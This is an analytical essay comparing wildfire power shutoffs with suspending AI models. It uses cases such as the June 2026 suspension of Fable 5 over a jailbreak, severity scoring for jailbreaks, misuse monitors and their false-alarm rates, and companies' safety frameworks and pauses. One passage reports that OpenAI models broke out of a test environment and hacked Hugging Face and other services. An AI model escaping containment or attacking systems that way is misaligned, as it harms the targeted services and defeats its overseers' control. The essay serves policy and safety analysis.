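Now suppose a two-day test would show whether the jailbreak works. There is an even chance that it does, and the risks and costs build up at a steady rate. A suspension avoids twice the loss shown in the table if the jailbreak works and nothing if it doesn't.

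When only this model can help, suspending it for the whole month, whatever the test shows, gains $50 million on average. Leaving it on during the two-day test and suspending it only if the jailbreak works gains about $65 million. Suspending it at once and restoring it if the jailbreak fails gains about $69 million, so the company should suspend the model before testing the jailbreak.

When other models can help, suspending for the whole month loses $5 million. Testing first and then suspending if the jailbreak works gains about $7.0 million, slightly more than the $6.7 million from suspending first. The gap would be wider in practice because customers incur some of the costs of a suspension in the first hour. A company whose customer service line depends on the model needs a replacement whether the suspension lasts two days or thirty.

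### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, so one could object that the arithmetic only makes a guess look precise. Utilities have this problem too, but they can partly solve it with records. Between 2000 and mid-2011, two Santa Ana windstorms coincided with official fire-weather warnings in SDG&E's territory. According to the CPUC, the company's equipment failed 149 times in those storms and reportedly started three wildfires, or about one for every 50 failures.

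This rate gives a rough estimate of how many fires a shutoff prevented. Southern California Edison (2025) reported finding nearly 90 potential ignition sources after the windstorm that January, on lines it had switched off. At one fire per 50 sources, the shutoffs prevented about two fires. PG&E found three cases of damage or hazard after it cut off 16,223 customers in June 2025, which implies about a 6% chance that the shutoff prevented a fire. Better records would improve these estimates, which are crude because the rate is based on only three fires and a branch caught in a wire may be less dangerous than a broken pole.

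AI providers have no such record of failures and disasters, but they can still calculate how much a suspension would have to reduce the risk to be justified, by dividing C + D by L. When only one model can help the attacker, this is $40 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.4%, so the company has to decide whether a suspension would prevent at least one disaster in every 250 such cases. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above or below 0.4%.

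If reasonable guesses differ on whether stopping or continuing would do more harm, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. California puts it on whoever wants to cut the power. For AI, the same rule would protect users from a suspension based on a vague fear, but it could also prevent a necessary one, because a new model has no long record of disasters to use as evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to require less evidence for the first few days, when a suspension does users relatively little harm, and more if it continues.

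The burden of proof also guards against suspensions justified by very large imagined losses. Someone who puts L at $10 trillion can justify the same $40 million suspension by claiming that it reduces the probability of disaster by one in 250,000. No test could confirm or refute such a small reduction, and a similar claim could justify suspending almost any capable model. So a decision-maker should ask for a figure for the loss and for evidence of how the disaster would happen and how a suspension would prevent it.

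### Catastrophe against convenience

Some people object to comparing the harms at all, because they think it is wrong to accept a risk of mass death so that other people can keep a convenient service. SDG&E came close to this position in 2009, when it said its plan was about public safety and not costs and benefits. The CPUC replied that traffic signals, life-support machines, water pumps and telephones need power. Both choices could kill people, so an operator that cared only about safety would still have to compare them.

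Nobody consistently applies the objection that convenience can never justify a risk of harm. An electric utility that did would never switch on its lines, because live power lines always carry some risk of fire.

A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. If C includes every small annoyance, enough of them will outweigh any number of deaths. A suspension that cost each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users one dollar would total $900 million, though none of them suffered real harm. Someone who finds this unacceptable can count only harm to dependent users. A milder approach is to give large disasters more weight than their expected cost, as PG&E's tool does.

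Leaving out inconvenience would barely weaken the case against a careless power shutoff, because people who lose power can be injured or fall seriously ill. It would greatly weaken the case against suspending a model like Fable 5, which had been available for three days and had a close substitute. C, the harm of stopping, would be almost zero, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a suspension. But there may be no reduction if attackers can use another model.

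## Setting the threshold for a suspension

An operator with only hours to decide cannot fully weigh the harms. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The operator therefore needs to do most of the weighing beforehand and turn the result into a threshold, meaning the observable conditions that trigger a suspension. Staff then only have to check whether those conditions hold. Publishing the threshold also lets customers see a suspension coming and a regulator check afterwards whether the company followed its own rule.

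Any threshold will sometimes lead to a false alarm (a suspension when no harm would have followed) or a miss (a harm that happened because the service stayed on). Lowering the threshold prevents some misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires better information.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a needless suspension does compared with a missed disaster. If it is worth suspending a service 250 times to prevent one disaster, as in the invented jailbreak example, even a well-placed threshold could produce 249 false alarms for each success. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is too low, though most of the people who lost the service will think it does.

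### San Diego's five triggers

Under its 2009 plan, San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) would have cut power to an area only when the area met five conditions at the same time. CPUC recorded the limits.

| Condition | Limit | Who or what supplies the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture in living plants | 75% or less | Cal Fire (the state fire department) and the US Forest Service, periodically |
| Moisture in dead vegetation | 10% or less | Local weather station |
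| Relative humidity | 20% or less | Local weather station |
| Red flag warning | In force for low humidity or high wind | National Weather Service |
| Wind at the top of a pole | Sustained 35 mph, or gusts of 55 mph with sustained 30 mph | Local weather station |

The moisture figures are the ratio of the water in a plant to its dry weight. A red flag warning is the weather service's highest fire alert. The service can issue one for very dry air without wind, which is one reason SDG&E needed a separate wind limit.

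Requiring all five conditions keeps shutoffs rare, because strong wind over wet ground starts few fires and dry, calm days are common. But it also means that one bad reading can prevent a shutoff. SDG&E divided the region into 17 areas and relied on a single weather station for each. The stations reported the wind once an hour and measured it at 6 metres, not at the 10-metre height of a pole, so the company lowered the limits by about 15%. Cal Fire thought the company's confidence in these stations was unwarranted.

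### What five miles an hour would change

SDG&E's reconstruction of past weather is unusually good evidence about false alarms because the power had stayed on during that weather, so the company could look up whether a fire had started. After a real shutoff, nobody can see whether the lines would have started one.

SDG&E's fire records began in August 2003, and from then on its shutoff plan would have cut the power on eight days. The company believed shutoffs on three of those days would each have prevented a fire. It identified no preventable fire on the other five. It is less clear how many fires the plan would have failed to prevent, because the company lacked the data for most of its wind-related fires, but the Witch Fire was certainly one.

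The readings that the California Public Utilities Commission published also show the effect of a slightly higher limit. If SDG&E had required gusts of 53 mph at its weather stations instead of 48 mph, and left its other limits alone, the power would have stayed on, at least at first, on 24 December 2004 and 8 February 2006, avoiding two false alarms. But the change would also have delayed or cancelled the shutoffs in six of the eight areas that met the limits on 21 and 22 October 2007, the days of the firestorm. Those six areas contained about 65,600 of the 70,600 accounts affected, counting some twice because the areas overlap.

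The published readings appear to date from the moment each area first met the limits. Winds may have grown stronger later, so a higher limit might have delayed some of the shutoffs rather than prevented them. Even so, the gusts that would have triggered the two harmless shutoffs were 48 and 49 mph, too close to the 50 to 52 mph gusts in the six areas in October 2007 for a wind limit to separate them with much confidence.

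### The objection that the wind limit was too low

The regulator's safety staff and a residents' group objected that California's construction rules already required power lines to withstand winds well above SDG&E's limit. They thought the company should repair any line that was unsafe at 35 mph and leave the power on. The commission agreed that winds of 35 mph come every year and that lines must operate safely in them. It accepted that SDG&E might have to cut the power if winds exceeded what its system was designed for. But it rejected the plan on other grounds and never ruled on the limits.

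The objection is a good argument about what SDG&E owed its customers, but it is a poor way to judge the danger. Six of the 13 wind-related fires began when a power line came down, and five began when a branch reportedly hit the wires, which stronger poles would not prevent. Only one entry in the company's list gives a wind speed. Whatever the rules required, that line fell in winds of 40 mph with gusts to 60 mph, slightly above the proposed limits.

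An operator has to set its threshold for the system as it is, including any faults it should have repaired, but this can give it less reason to repair them. SDG&E's plan had this problem. The company was strengthening some of its power lines to withstand 85 mph gusts but intended to shut them off under the same conditions as the rest, so the work would not have reduced shutoffs for customers.

### How utilities set thresholds now

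Utilities have since combined vegetation and weather readings into a single score, called a fire-potential index. SDG&E's index runs to 17, and the company rates 15 or more as extreme. Southern California Edison (SCE) has generally required a score of at least 12 on a similar index before it considers a shutoff.

Wind limits now differ from one circuit to the next. In the years before the Eaton fire of January 2025, SCE's usual starting point was a sustained wind of 31 mph or gusts of 46 mph for bare wires, and 40 mph or gusts of 58 mph for sections with insulated wires. The company could lower the limit where it knew of unrepaired damage. Setting limits by circuit partly answers the objection of 2009, because customers on a strengthened line lose power less often.

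PG&E relies more on probabilities. In its recent filings, a circuit first has to meet minimum conditions, including sustained wind above 19 mph, humidity below 30% and moisture in dead vegetation below 9%. That wind limit is much lower than the one SDG&E proposed, but it only selects circuits for closer examination. PG&E then combines the chance that the weather will make equipment on the circuit start a fire with the chance that a fire there would become catastrophic, both of which it estimates.

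In an invented example, one circuit has a 2% chance of starting a fire and a 1% chance that the fire becomes catastrophic, so its combined risk is 0.02%. A second circuit has sturdier equipment and only a 0.5% chance of starting a fire, but it runs through a dry canyon where 10% of fires become catastrophic. Its combined risk is 0.05%, so PG&E should switch it off first, even though a limit based on wind alone would rank the two circuits in the opposite order.

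The method uses more of what the company knows, but it is harder for outsiders to check. They would need the company's model and the records behind it to check a probability, whereas anyone can look up whether gusts reached 46 mph.

### Damage found on dead lines

The best evidence that a power shutoff was worthwhile is the damage crews find before restoring power. After the Idyllwild shutoff of 2003, Southern California Edison's crews found trees on the lines in six places, and the company concluded that it had prevented a possible catastrophe. In the much larger shutoff that began on 26 October 2019, PG&E found 328 instances of damage or hazard.

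Not all of these would have started a fire. At the rough rate in SDG&E's records of one fire for every 50 failures, PG&E avoided six or seven fires. But that rate is based on only three fires, so chance alone could put the number anywhere from about one to 19. If PG&E's damage was comparable to SDG&E's, it probably avoided at least one fire. Most such fires stay small. Ten of the 13 wind-related fires on SDG&E's list burned a total of 145 acres.

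A raw count also favours large shutoffs, since crews who inspect more lines find more damage. PG&E found one instance of damage for every 2,950 accounts it cut off on 26 October, and one for every 6,900 in the shutoff three days earlier. This suggests the later storm was more dangerous to the network, though comparing damage per mile of line would be fairer.

Finding no damage after a power shutoff is weaker evidence than finding some. PG&E's crews found no damage after the July 2026 shutoff, so it was probably a false alarm. But wires that slap together in the wind can throw sparks without leaving damage, so the inspection can't prove that the shutoff was unnecessary.

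Inspecting lines that were shut off also doesn't show how often dangerous lines were left on. To find out whether a threshold is too high, a regulator would need to know how often equipment failed on circuits that came close to the limit but stayed on. Utilities already record failures on live lines, so the regulator should be able to compare these circuits with those just above the limit. If circuits just below the limit failed nearly as often as those just above it, the limit would be a poor way to identify dangerous circuits.

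### Lahaina and Eaton

After two recent fires, people accused utilities of misses, and many of the survivors have sued. In both cases, the official findings on the cause complicate the accusation.

The fire that destroyed much of Lahaina, Hawaii, on 8 August 2023 killed 102 people. A red flag warning was in effect, but Hawaiian Electric had no programme for preventive shutoffs and did not start one until July 2024. In October 2024, the Maui fire department and federal investigators concluded that broken power lines had ignited vegetation when they were re-energised that morning. Firefighters believed they had put the fire out, but it rekindled in the afternoon and spread through the town. By then, according to the company, its lines in the area had been without power for more than six hours.

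A power shutoff before dawn would probably have prevented the disaster, but by midday it would have been too late. Hawaiian Electric's failure was that it had no threshold for a shutoff, rather than one set slightly too high.

Southern California Edison (SCE) had a wind threshold for shutting off power lines when the Eaton fire began on 7 January 2025. It had already shut off smaller distribution lines nearby, but it left the high-voltage transmission lines through Eaton Canyon on and said the wind there had not reached the threshold. County investigators have since traced the fire to an idle transmission tower.

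Whether a lower limit would have prevented the fire depends on how the idle line produced sparks. If the live lines beside it induced the current, shutting them off would have prevented it. The company could also have prevented the fire by removing or properly earthing the idle line years earlier, without cutting power to customers. A threshold based only on the strength of live equipment can leave out this kind of danger.

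### Thresholds for one request and for a whole service

AI providers already apply thresholds to individual requests. A safety classifier scores each request and blocks it if the score is too high. For Fable 5, Anthropic set the limit low enough to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. It made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model, but still expected some jailbreaks to get through the margin without reaching anything harmful.

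Blocking a request by mistake inconveniences a user only slightly, so a provider can tolerate many such false alarms, but it could not suspend the service at each one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse immediately after replying. On Fable 5, the method flags 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier finds, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

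If one conversation in 10,000 is seriously harmful, ten million conversations would include 1,000 harmful ones. A monitor with those error rates would catch 940 of them and wrongly flag about 100,000 other conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Such flags are useful for deciding which conversations a person or a better classifier should examine next, but they are far too unreliable to justify suspending a model. A suspension needs evidence that the safeguards are failing in general, such as one technique that reliably defeats them.

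### What the safety frameworks provide for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies twelve companies with published safety policies for their most capable models. These policies usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. The thresholds mainly determine what protection a model needs before release, when the company can spend weeks on testing, rather than when to suspend a service already in use.

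Anthropic once had a rule for models already in use that turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could immediately supply. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for some topics. If these didn't reduce the risk enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one, which amounts to a rollback. The company expected to need this rarely. It also promised to prepare and rehearse its response to severe jailbreaks, including restricting access in an emergency.

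The promise dates from the first version of the policy, in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic then committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

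Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer. It makes firmer commitments only for certain situations, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026, a week after Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

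Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, which must cover all its public models and explain whether their benefits justify their risks. A threshold is supposed to stand in for this full weighing. The reports should improve the company's judgement, but someone who is told about a serious jailbreak cannot wait for the next report.

The current policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks, the danger at the centre of the June dispute. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why companies find such a threshold hard to define. New vulnerabilities appear and old ones get fixed, so an ability that looks extreme today may be routine later. The same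 skill also lets attackers find flaws and defenders fix them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also built their frameworks mainly around development and release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model rated "High" and during development for one rated "Critical". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release, and provides for reviewing the case afterwards. Either company could withdraw a model after such a review, but neither specified an observable condition that would require it to.

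The gap extends beyond these three companies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the published frameworks sometimes lack both numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide. Without them, staff would have to work out during an emergency what danger is serious enough to justify a suspension and who decides.

### The pauses of August and November 2026

OpenAI has acted on one of its thresholds, but by pausing training rather than a service in use. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI had also concluded that a different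 model, the unreleased Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its framework committed it to pausing development.

OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. Its largest planned training runs of one type remained on hold after the two weeks, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued, and nobody outside the company lost a service.

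The company also adopted a one-hour threshold for pausing a model in training or testing. Its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to pause, the reverse of California's presumption that the power stays on. That makes sense where a pause wastes computing time but harms no customers. In a public service that people depend on, the same rule would cause far more damage with each false alarm.

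When OpenAI rates a model "Critical", it must stop and build better safeguards, but it can release the model once it believes they are good enough. In November, for example, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates "Critical".

Anthropic, by contrast, paused before release. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until it had improved its filters against misuse. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Because these measures put off benefits that people did not yet have, they show that a company will accept a delay before release, but not that it would withdraw a model that people already rely on.

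### Whether the June bypass was serious enough

There was no agreed threshold for suspending the service when officials learned of Amazon's jailbreak report in June 2026. As a result, both sides argued about how serious the bypass was after the government had decided to act.

Anthropic based its case on what the technique had achieved. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Thousands of hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a general standard of recalling a model over one such weakness would halt nearly all new releases. After two more weeks of examination, Anthropic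 still classed the technique as a minor bypass that had exposed only routine defensive work.

The government never published a comparable assessment, so its case has to be inferred from its actions and officials' statements. With its full abilities, as Mythos 5, the model was better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In the public version, only the safeguards kept users from those abilities. A bypass found within two days of release could reasonably worry officials even if its first results were harmless, because somebody might extend it. Besides listing flaws, the report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. The letter ordering the suspension concerned possible use by foreign military intelligence, which would have more time and skill than most attackers.

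The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic was measuring the damage the known technique could do, while officials seem to have feared that it pointed to weaknesses in the other safeguards. Similarly, a utility that finds one broken fitting on a line may be able to replace it easily, but it also needs to know whether many others are about to fail.

Anthropic has the stronger case on the evidence now public. Outsiders can repeat its comparison with weaker models. It also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which tried both the old and new safeguards, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a strong incentive to present the findings favourably, but the government has offered nothing specific against them. But officials could not have known all this on 12 June. They have a stronger argument for a short suspension while experts checked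 whether the technique extended further, though that argument weakened with each day that nobody showed it did.

### Anthropic's severity score

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft after Fable 5 returned, and SecurityBrief UK described how it adds up four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
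- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total places the jailbreak in one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result, for example if no quick repair is possible or if several jailbreaks are more dangerous in combination, but they may not lower it, a rule that accepts more false alarms in order to reduce misses.

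Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have scored high, since the example assumes that nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other models gain the same capability, even if nobody fixes it.

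In the June case, the score depends almost entirely on whether one accepts Anthropic's tests. If weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was CJS-0, regardless of its other scores.

An assessor who thought the technique also exposed a capability that other models lacked would have to continue scoring. Breadth would score above zero if the technique worked on different kinds of vulnerability, but low if it worked only in a narrow setting. Discoverability would score zero if Amazon's researchers had needed months of specialist work or had kept the method confidential, and high if outsiders could easily have found it. The public evidence is too thin to determine these scores, and none of it suggests a result in the critical band.

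The draft has a weakness as a way to settle such disputes, because one party wrote it and made its own main argument the deciding test. The test is sensible, but someone other than the developer should apply it. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

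The proposal has since moved beyond Anthropic. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, put forward a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*). It is modeled on CVSS, which security teams already use to rank software flaws. Wider adoption would help companies and officials compare findings, but an industry body is not an independent judge either.

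To serve as a threshold, a severity score must also be tied to an action. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but it names no score at which it would suspend the model. A provider could commit to suspending a model when an independent assessor rates a jailbreak CJS-4 and no fix or restriction can contain it within a set number of hours. The June bypass, as Anthropic described it, would have fallen far short of that threshold. Addressing the government's fear of foreign military use would have required a separate threshold, because the score measures what a jailbreak makes possible, not who is likely to use it.

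## Warning users before the service stops

Customers can use a published threshold to see what kind of event could stop a service, but they also need to know when a stop is about to happen. A household warned a day before a power shutoff can charge batteries, store water or arrange to stay with relatives. A company that relies on an AI model can use advance notice to save its work and test a replacement. How much a warning helps depends on who it is sent to, how early it is sent, what information it includes and whether it arrives.

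### California's timetable

CPUC's *Decision Adopting Deenergization (Public Safety Power Shutoff) Guidelines (Phase 1 Guidelines)* (2019) set the intervals that utilities should keep to whenever possible.

| When | Who should hear |
|---|---|
| 48–72 hours before the shutoff | Public safety partners, and neighbouring local governments that may also lose power |
| 24–48 hours before | All other affected customers |
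| 1–4 hours before, if possible | All affected customers |
| When the power goes off | All affected customers |
| Just before it comes back | All affected customers |
| When everyone has power again | All affected customers |

Public safety partners include the emergency services, water and phone companies, and state agencies. Many commenters on the draft rules wanted critical facilities and vulnerable people to have priority too. The CPUC left most of these facilities and people out of the group warned earliest, reasoning that the organisations that would have to protect everyone else should be ready first. A utility may add others to the group.

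This gives someone on home oxygen the same minimum notice as a neighbour who only needs to empty the freezer. The CPUC relied on other measures to help people who need more time, such as helping them plan before the fire season and, where necessary, sending someone to their door.

The intervals are targets. According to CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022), a utility can still cut the power if a danger develops too quickly for it to follow the rules, but it must report which requirements it missed and why. Putting safety before notice is sensible when a fire could kill people, but it makes the report important, because a utility could otherwise blame the weather for its own poor preparation.

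### What a warning has to tell people

Under the 2019 guidelines, a message to customers must state who is sending it, what the threat is, whether the threat affects the customer's location, what the customer should do, how long the shutoff will last, and when the next update will come.

Some utilities objected to estimating how long a shutoff would last. The CPUC replied that they could estimate a range from the weather forecast, such as two to seven days. A range that wide may still be too vague to act on, because a shopkeeper might try to save stock with ice during a two-day shutoff but throw it out for a seven-day one. The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers before the CPUC, later concluded that PG&E's estimates in 2019 were too imprecise to mean anything.

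The guidelines also require utilities to send each warning by several routes, including phone calls, texts, email and social media, and in several languages. California's emergency managers say that people "rarely act on a single warning message alone" and look for confirmation elsewhere. A utility must also plan how to reach people after the power goes off, when their phones and internet connections may have failed. An AI provider has a similar problem if it normally announces changes inside the product it is about to switch off.

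### Who missed out in 2019

PG&E failed to warn roughly 50,000 customers in October 2019, less than 3% of the accounts it cut off that month. That was a fairly good result for a first attempt on such a scale, but PG&E did much worse at warning the customers who most needed time to prepare. Cal Advocates found that 14,966 medical baseline customers, almost a fifth of PG&E's total, did not get 24 hours' notice. Southern California Edison (SCE) failed to give timely notice to 1,498 of its 3,967 medical baseline customers, or 38%.

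The CPUC's safety staff also counted the customers who did not get even two hours' notice. Their figures for PG&E's five shutoffs add up to 49,300 customers, or 2.5% of the accounts affected. San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) missed 1,907 customers in two shutoffs, nearly 7% of the accounts it cut off that autumn. The commission still concluded that SDG&E had reasonably complied with the notice rules and that the other two utilities often had not. It judged the content and timing of all the notices, so a company could do well overall while missing a larger share of its customers.

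Many of PG&E's failures to warn customers came from poor records. It had no contact details for some customers, and for others it had not recorded which local transformer supplied them. The company could therefore know which line it was about to switch off without knowing which customers would lose power. Other failures came from bad weather forecasts. On 23 November, SCE cut off 1,192 customers without notice because conditions had changed. Utilities can correct their records before the fire season, but they cannot predict every storm.

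Even with complete records, a warning would not reach tenants whose landlord holds the account for the whole building, or visitors, who have no account. The problem is larger for AI providers. A provider can email the company that pays for access to its model, but it usually has no way to contact the people who use that company's products. A hospital may therefore hear of a suspension only from the maker of its note-taking software.

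Warnings also created a surge in demand for information. PG&E's website failed, and SCE's had problems too because its traffic rose from 1 million page views to 1.7 million and then 2.5 million during its first shutoff. A company should test whether its website can handle such a surge before directing users there.

### Local officials without usable maps

PG&E warned its public safety partners on time in only one of its five shutoffs. The phone company AT&T learned of the 9 October shutoff hours after it began, and the city of Santa Rosa learned of it roughly an hour after losing power. PG&E kept changing the start time it gave other officials. It delayed San Jose's shutoff by 20 hours in total, and city emergency staff who could have been doing other work stood by throughout.

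Officials needed detailed maps to work out which pumps, clinics and traffic signals would lose power. PG&E gave them outlines that covered too large an area, and it did not give San Jose maps of the individual circuits. SCE had put its map files on a second server that its partners could have used when its website struggled, but it did not effectively tell them that the server existed.

During the shutoffs, PG&E also required local governments to sign confidentiality agreements before it would share customer information. San Jose learned from the county who some of its medical baseline customers were, only 30 minutes before their power went off. The CPUC found it "inconceivable" that PG&E had not obtained the agreements earlier. The privacy concern was legitimate, but PG&E could have foreseen it in the spring as easily as in October.

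PG&E's staff were not well prepared either. According to Carrier Management, the Associated Press found that only a handful of the company's emergency personnel had trained in the disaster-response system California had used for a generation. PG&E acknowledged that its handling of the shutoffs fell short of what customers deserved.

### Shutoffs since 2019

Later shutoffs went more smoothly, but the same kinds of fault continued. In 2022 the regulator announced fines of more than $22 million over shutoffs in 2020. PG&E had notified some customers late and, in some areas, misreported when power would return, according to CBS News' *PG&E Among California Utilities Fined $22M Over 2020 Power Shutoffs*. SCE called the order counterproductive and said it ignored the company's progress since the early stages of the programme, when the rules were still changing. That is a fair point about judging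 progress, but customers in 2020 still needed accurate warnings.

In July 2026, PG&E notified its public safety partners late despite seven years of practice, so experience does not guarantee early warnings. But this was one event affecting a few thousand customers, which is weak evidence of how often the company usually complies.

Xcel Energy carried out Colorado's first preventive power shutoff on 5 and 6 April 2024, cutting off thousands of customers before a windstorm. Route Fifty's *Powering down* reports that customers and officials complained of too little warning and explanation, and that Governor Jared Polis told state regulators to investigate. The complaints don't show how many people Xcel failed to reach, but they resembled those in California, even though Xcel could have studied five years of mistakes there and had far fewer people to warn than PG&E. An AI provider carrying out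 its first large suspension should expect to make similar mistakes unless it has rehearsed.

### Warnings that come to nothing

The earlier an operator warns people, the more often it will have to cancel the shutoff. The CPUC chose not to require longer notice partly because it feared that very early warnings would confuse people or make them indifferent, particularly if the power then stayed on. Utilities file reports on cancelled shutoffs, so the regulator can see how often cancellations happen.

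In the simplest case, a warning is worth sending if the chance of a shutoff is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparation would prevent. For example, if a household spends $20 on ice and batteries to save $100 of food during a power shutoff, a warning is worth sending when the chance of a shutoff is above 20%. If a false warning also makes people less likely to prepare next time, the operator should set a higher threshold.

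Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely for tornadoes, and they disagree about it. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. In a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. People also tended to think warnings were more accurate than they were.

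The casualty study measured what happened in real tornadoes, which is stronger evidence than what people say they do. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. Neither study establishes how people respond to power shutoffs. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes less than an hour and costs nothing, while preparing for a long outage can take a day and cost a lot. People might therefore stop heeding shutoff warnings after fewer false alarms.

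California's timetable limits the problem by giving the least certain warnings to the fewest people. Emergency managers, who expect to prepare for events that never happen, hear first. The public hears a day later, when the forecast is more accurate. Similarly, an AI provider could tell a hospital's software supplier about a serious jailbreak while still checking the evidence, and tell everyone else only once a suspension is likely.

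### The 90 minutes of June 2026

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest confirmation that Anthropic had only 90 minutes to withdraw its models. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides of the dispute, and reported that the Commerce Department set the deadline before it imposed the export controls. The 90-minute figure agrees with Axios, whose source put the call at 1 pm and so the deadline at 2:30 pm.

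Tech Brew's *Why the US gov forced Anthropic’s top models offline* instead counted the 90 minutes from the written order at 5:21 pm. That is probably a mistake, since the two more detailed accounts put the deadline before the written order.

The 90-minute figure is credible, but when reports describe a source for it, that source is close to Anthropic. The company's public statement gives the time of the letter but does not mention 90 minutes, and the White House did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

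Accounts differ on whether the 1 pm call was the first warning. Officials said they had already pressed Anthropic that morning to withdraw the model, but a source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it had received no earlier communication about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks were about the jailbreak and officials only later described it as a national security threat. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government had not objected.

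### What Anthropic's customers were told

According to Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic issued its public statement after the models went offline, about nine hours after the 1 pm call. If so, customers who did not follow the news learned of the suspension when the models stopped working.

The statement would only partly have met California's standard for a warning. Anthropic said who had ordered the suspension and which models it affected. It described the threat as far as it understood it, but disputed that the threat was serious. It did not tell customers what to do next, beyond assuring them that its other models would keep working. It gave no estimate of how long the suspension would last, saying only that it hoped to restore access as soon as possible. It apologised and promised more details within 24 hours.

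Anthropic could hardly have estimated how long a suspension would last, because that depended on the government. But it could have told customers that afternoon that they might lose access to the models. It had reasons not to, since it was still trying to change officials' minds, and if it had succeeded, a warning would have alarmed customers needlessly. A Californian utility faces the same uncertainty with every forecast, and the CPUC still expects it to tell customers as soon as a shutoff is likely. By 2:30 pm, the deadline had passed and the government had not changed its position, so a suspension was at least a serious possibility.

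A few hours' warning would have made little difference to most users, because they could switch to Opus 4.8. A company running long automated tasks on Fable 5 would have benefited more, because it could have finished them or saved its progress. The law firm Steptoe concluded that businesses should not let anything critical depend on a single model. This is good advice for a firm that can afford to test two models, but providers should still give notice.

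### Character.AI and the retirement of old models

AI companies give much more notice when they choose the date themselves. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit as the date approached. The company had faced lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harming their children, including one over a 14-year-old's suicide.

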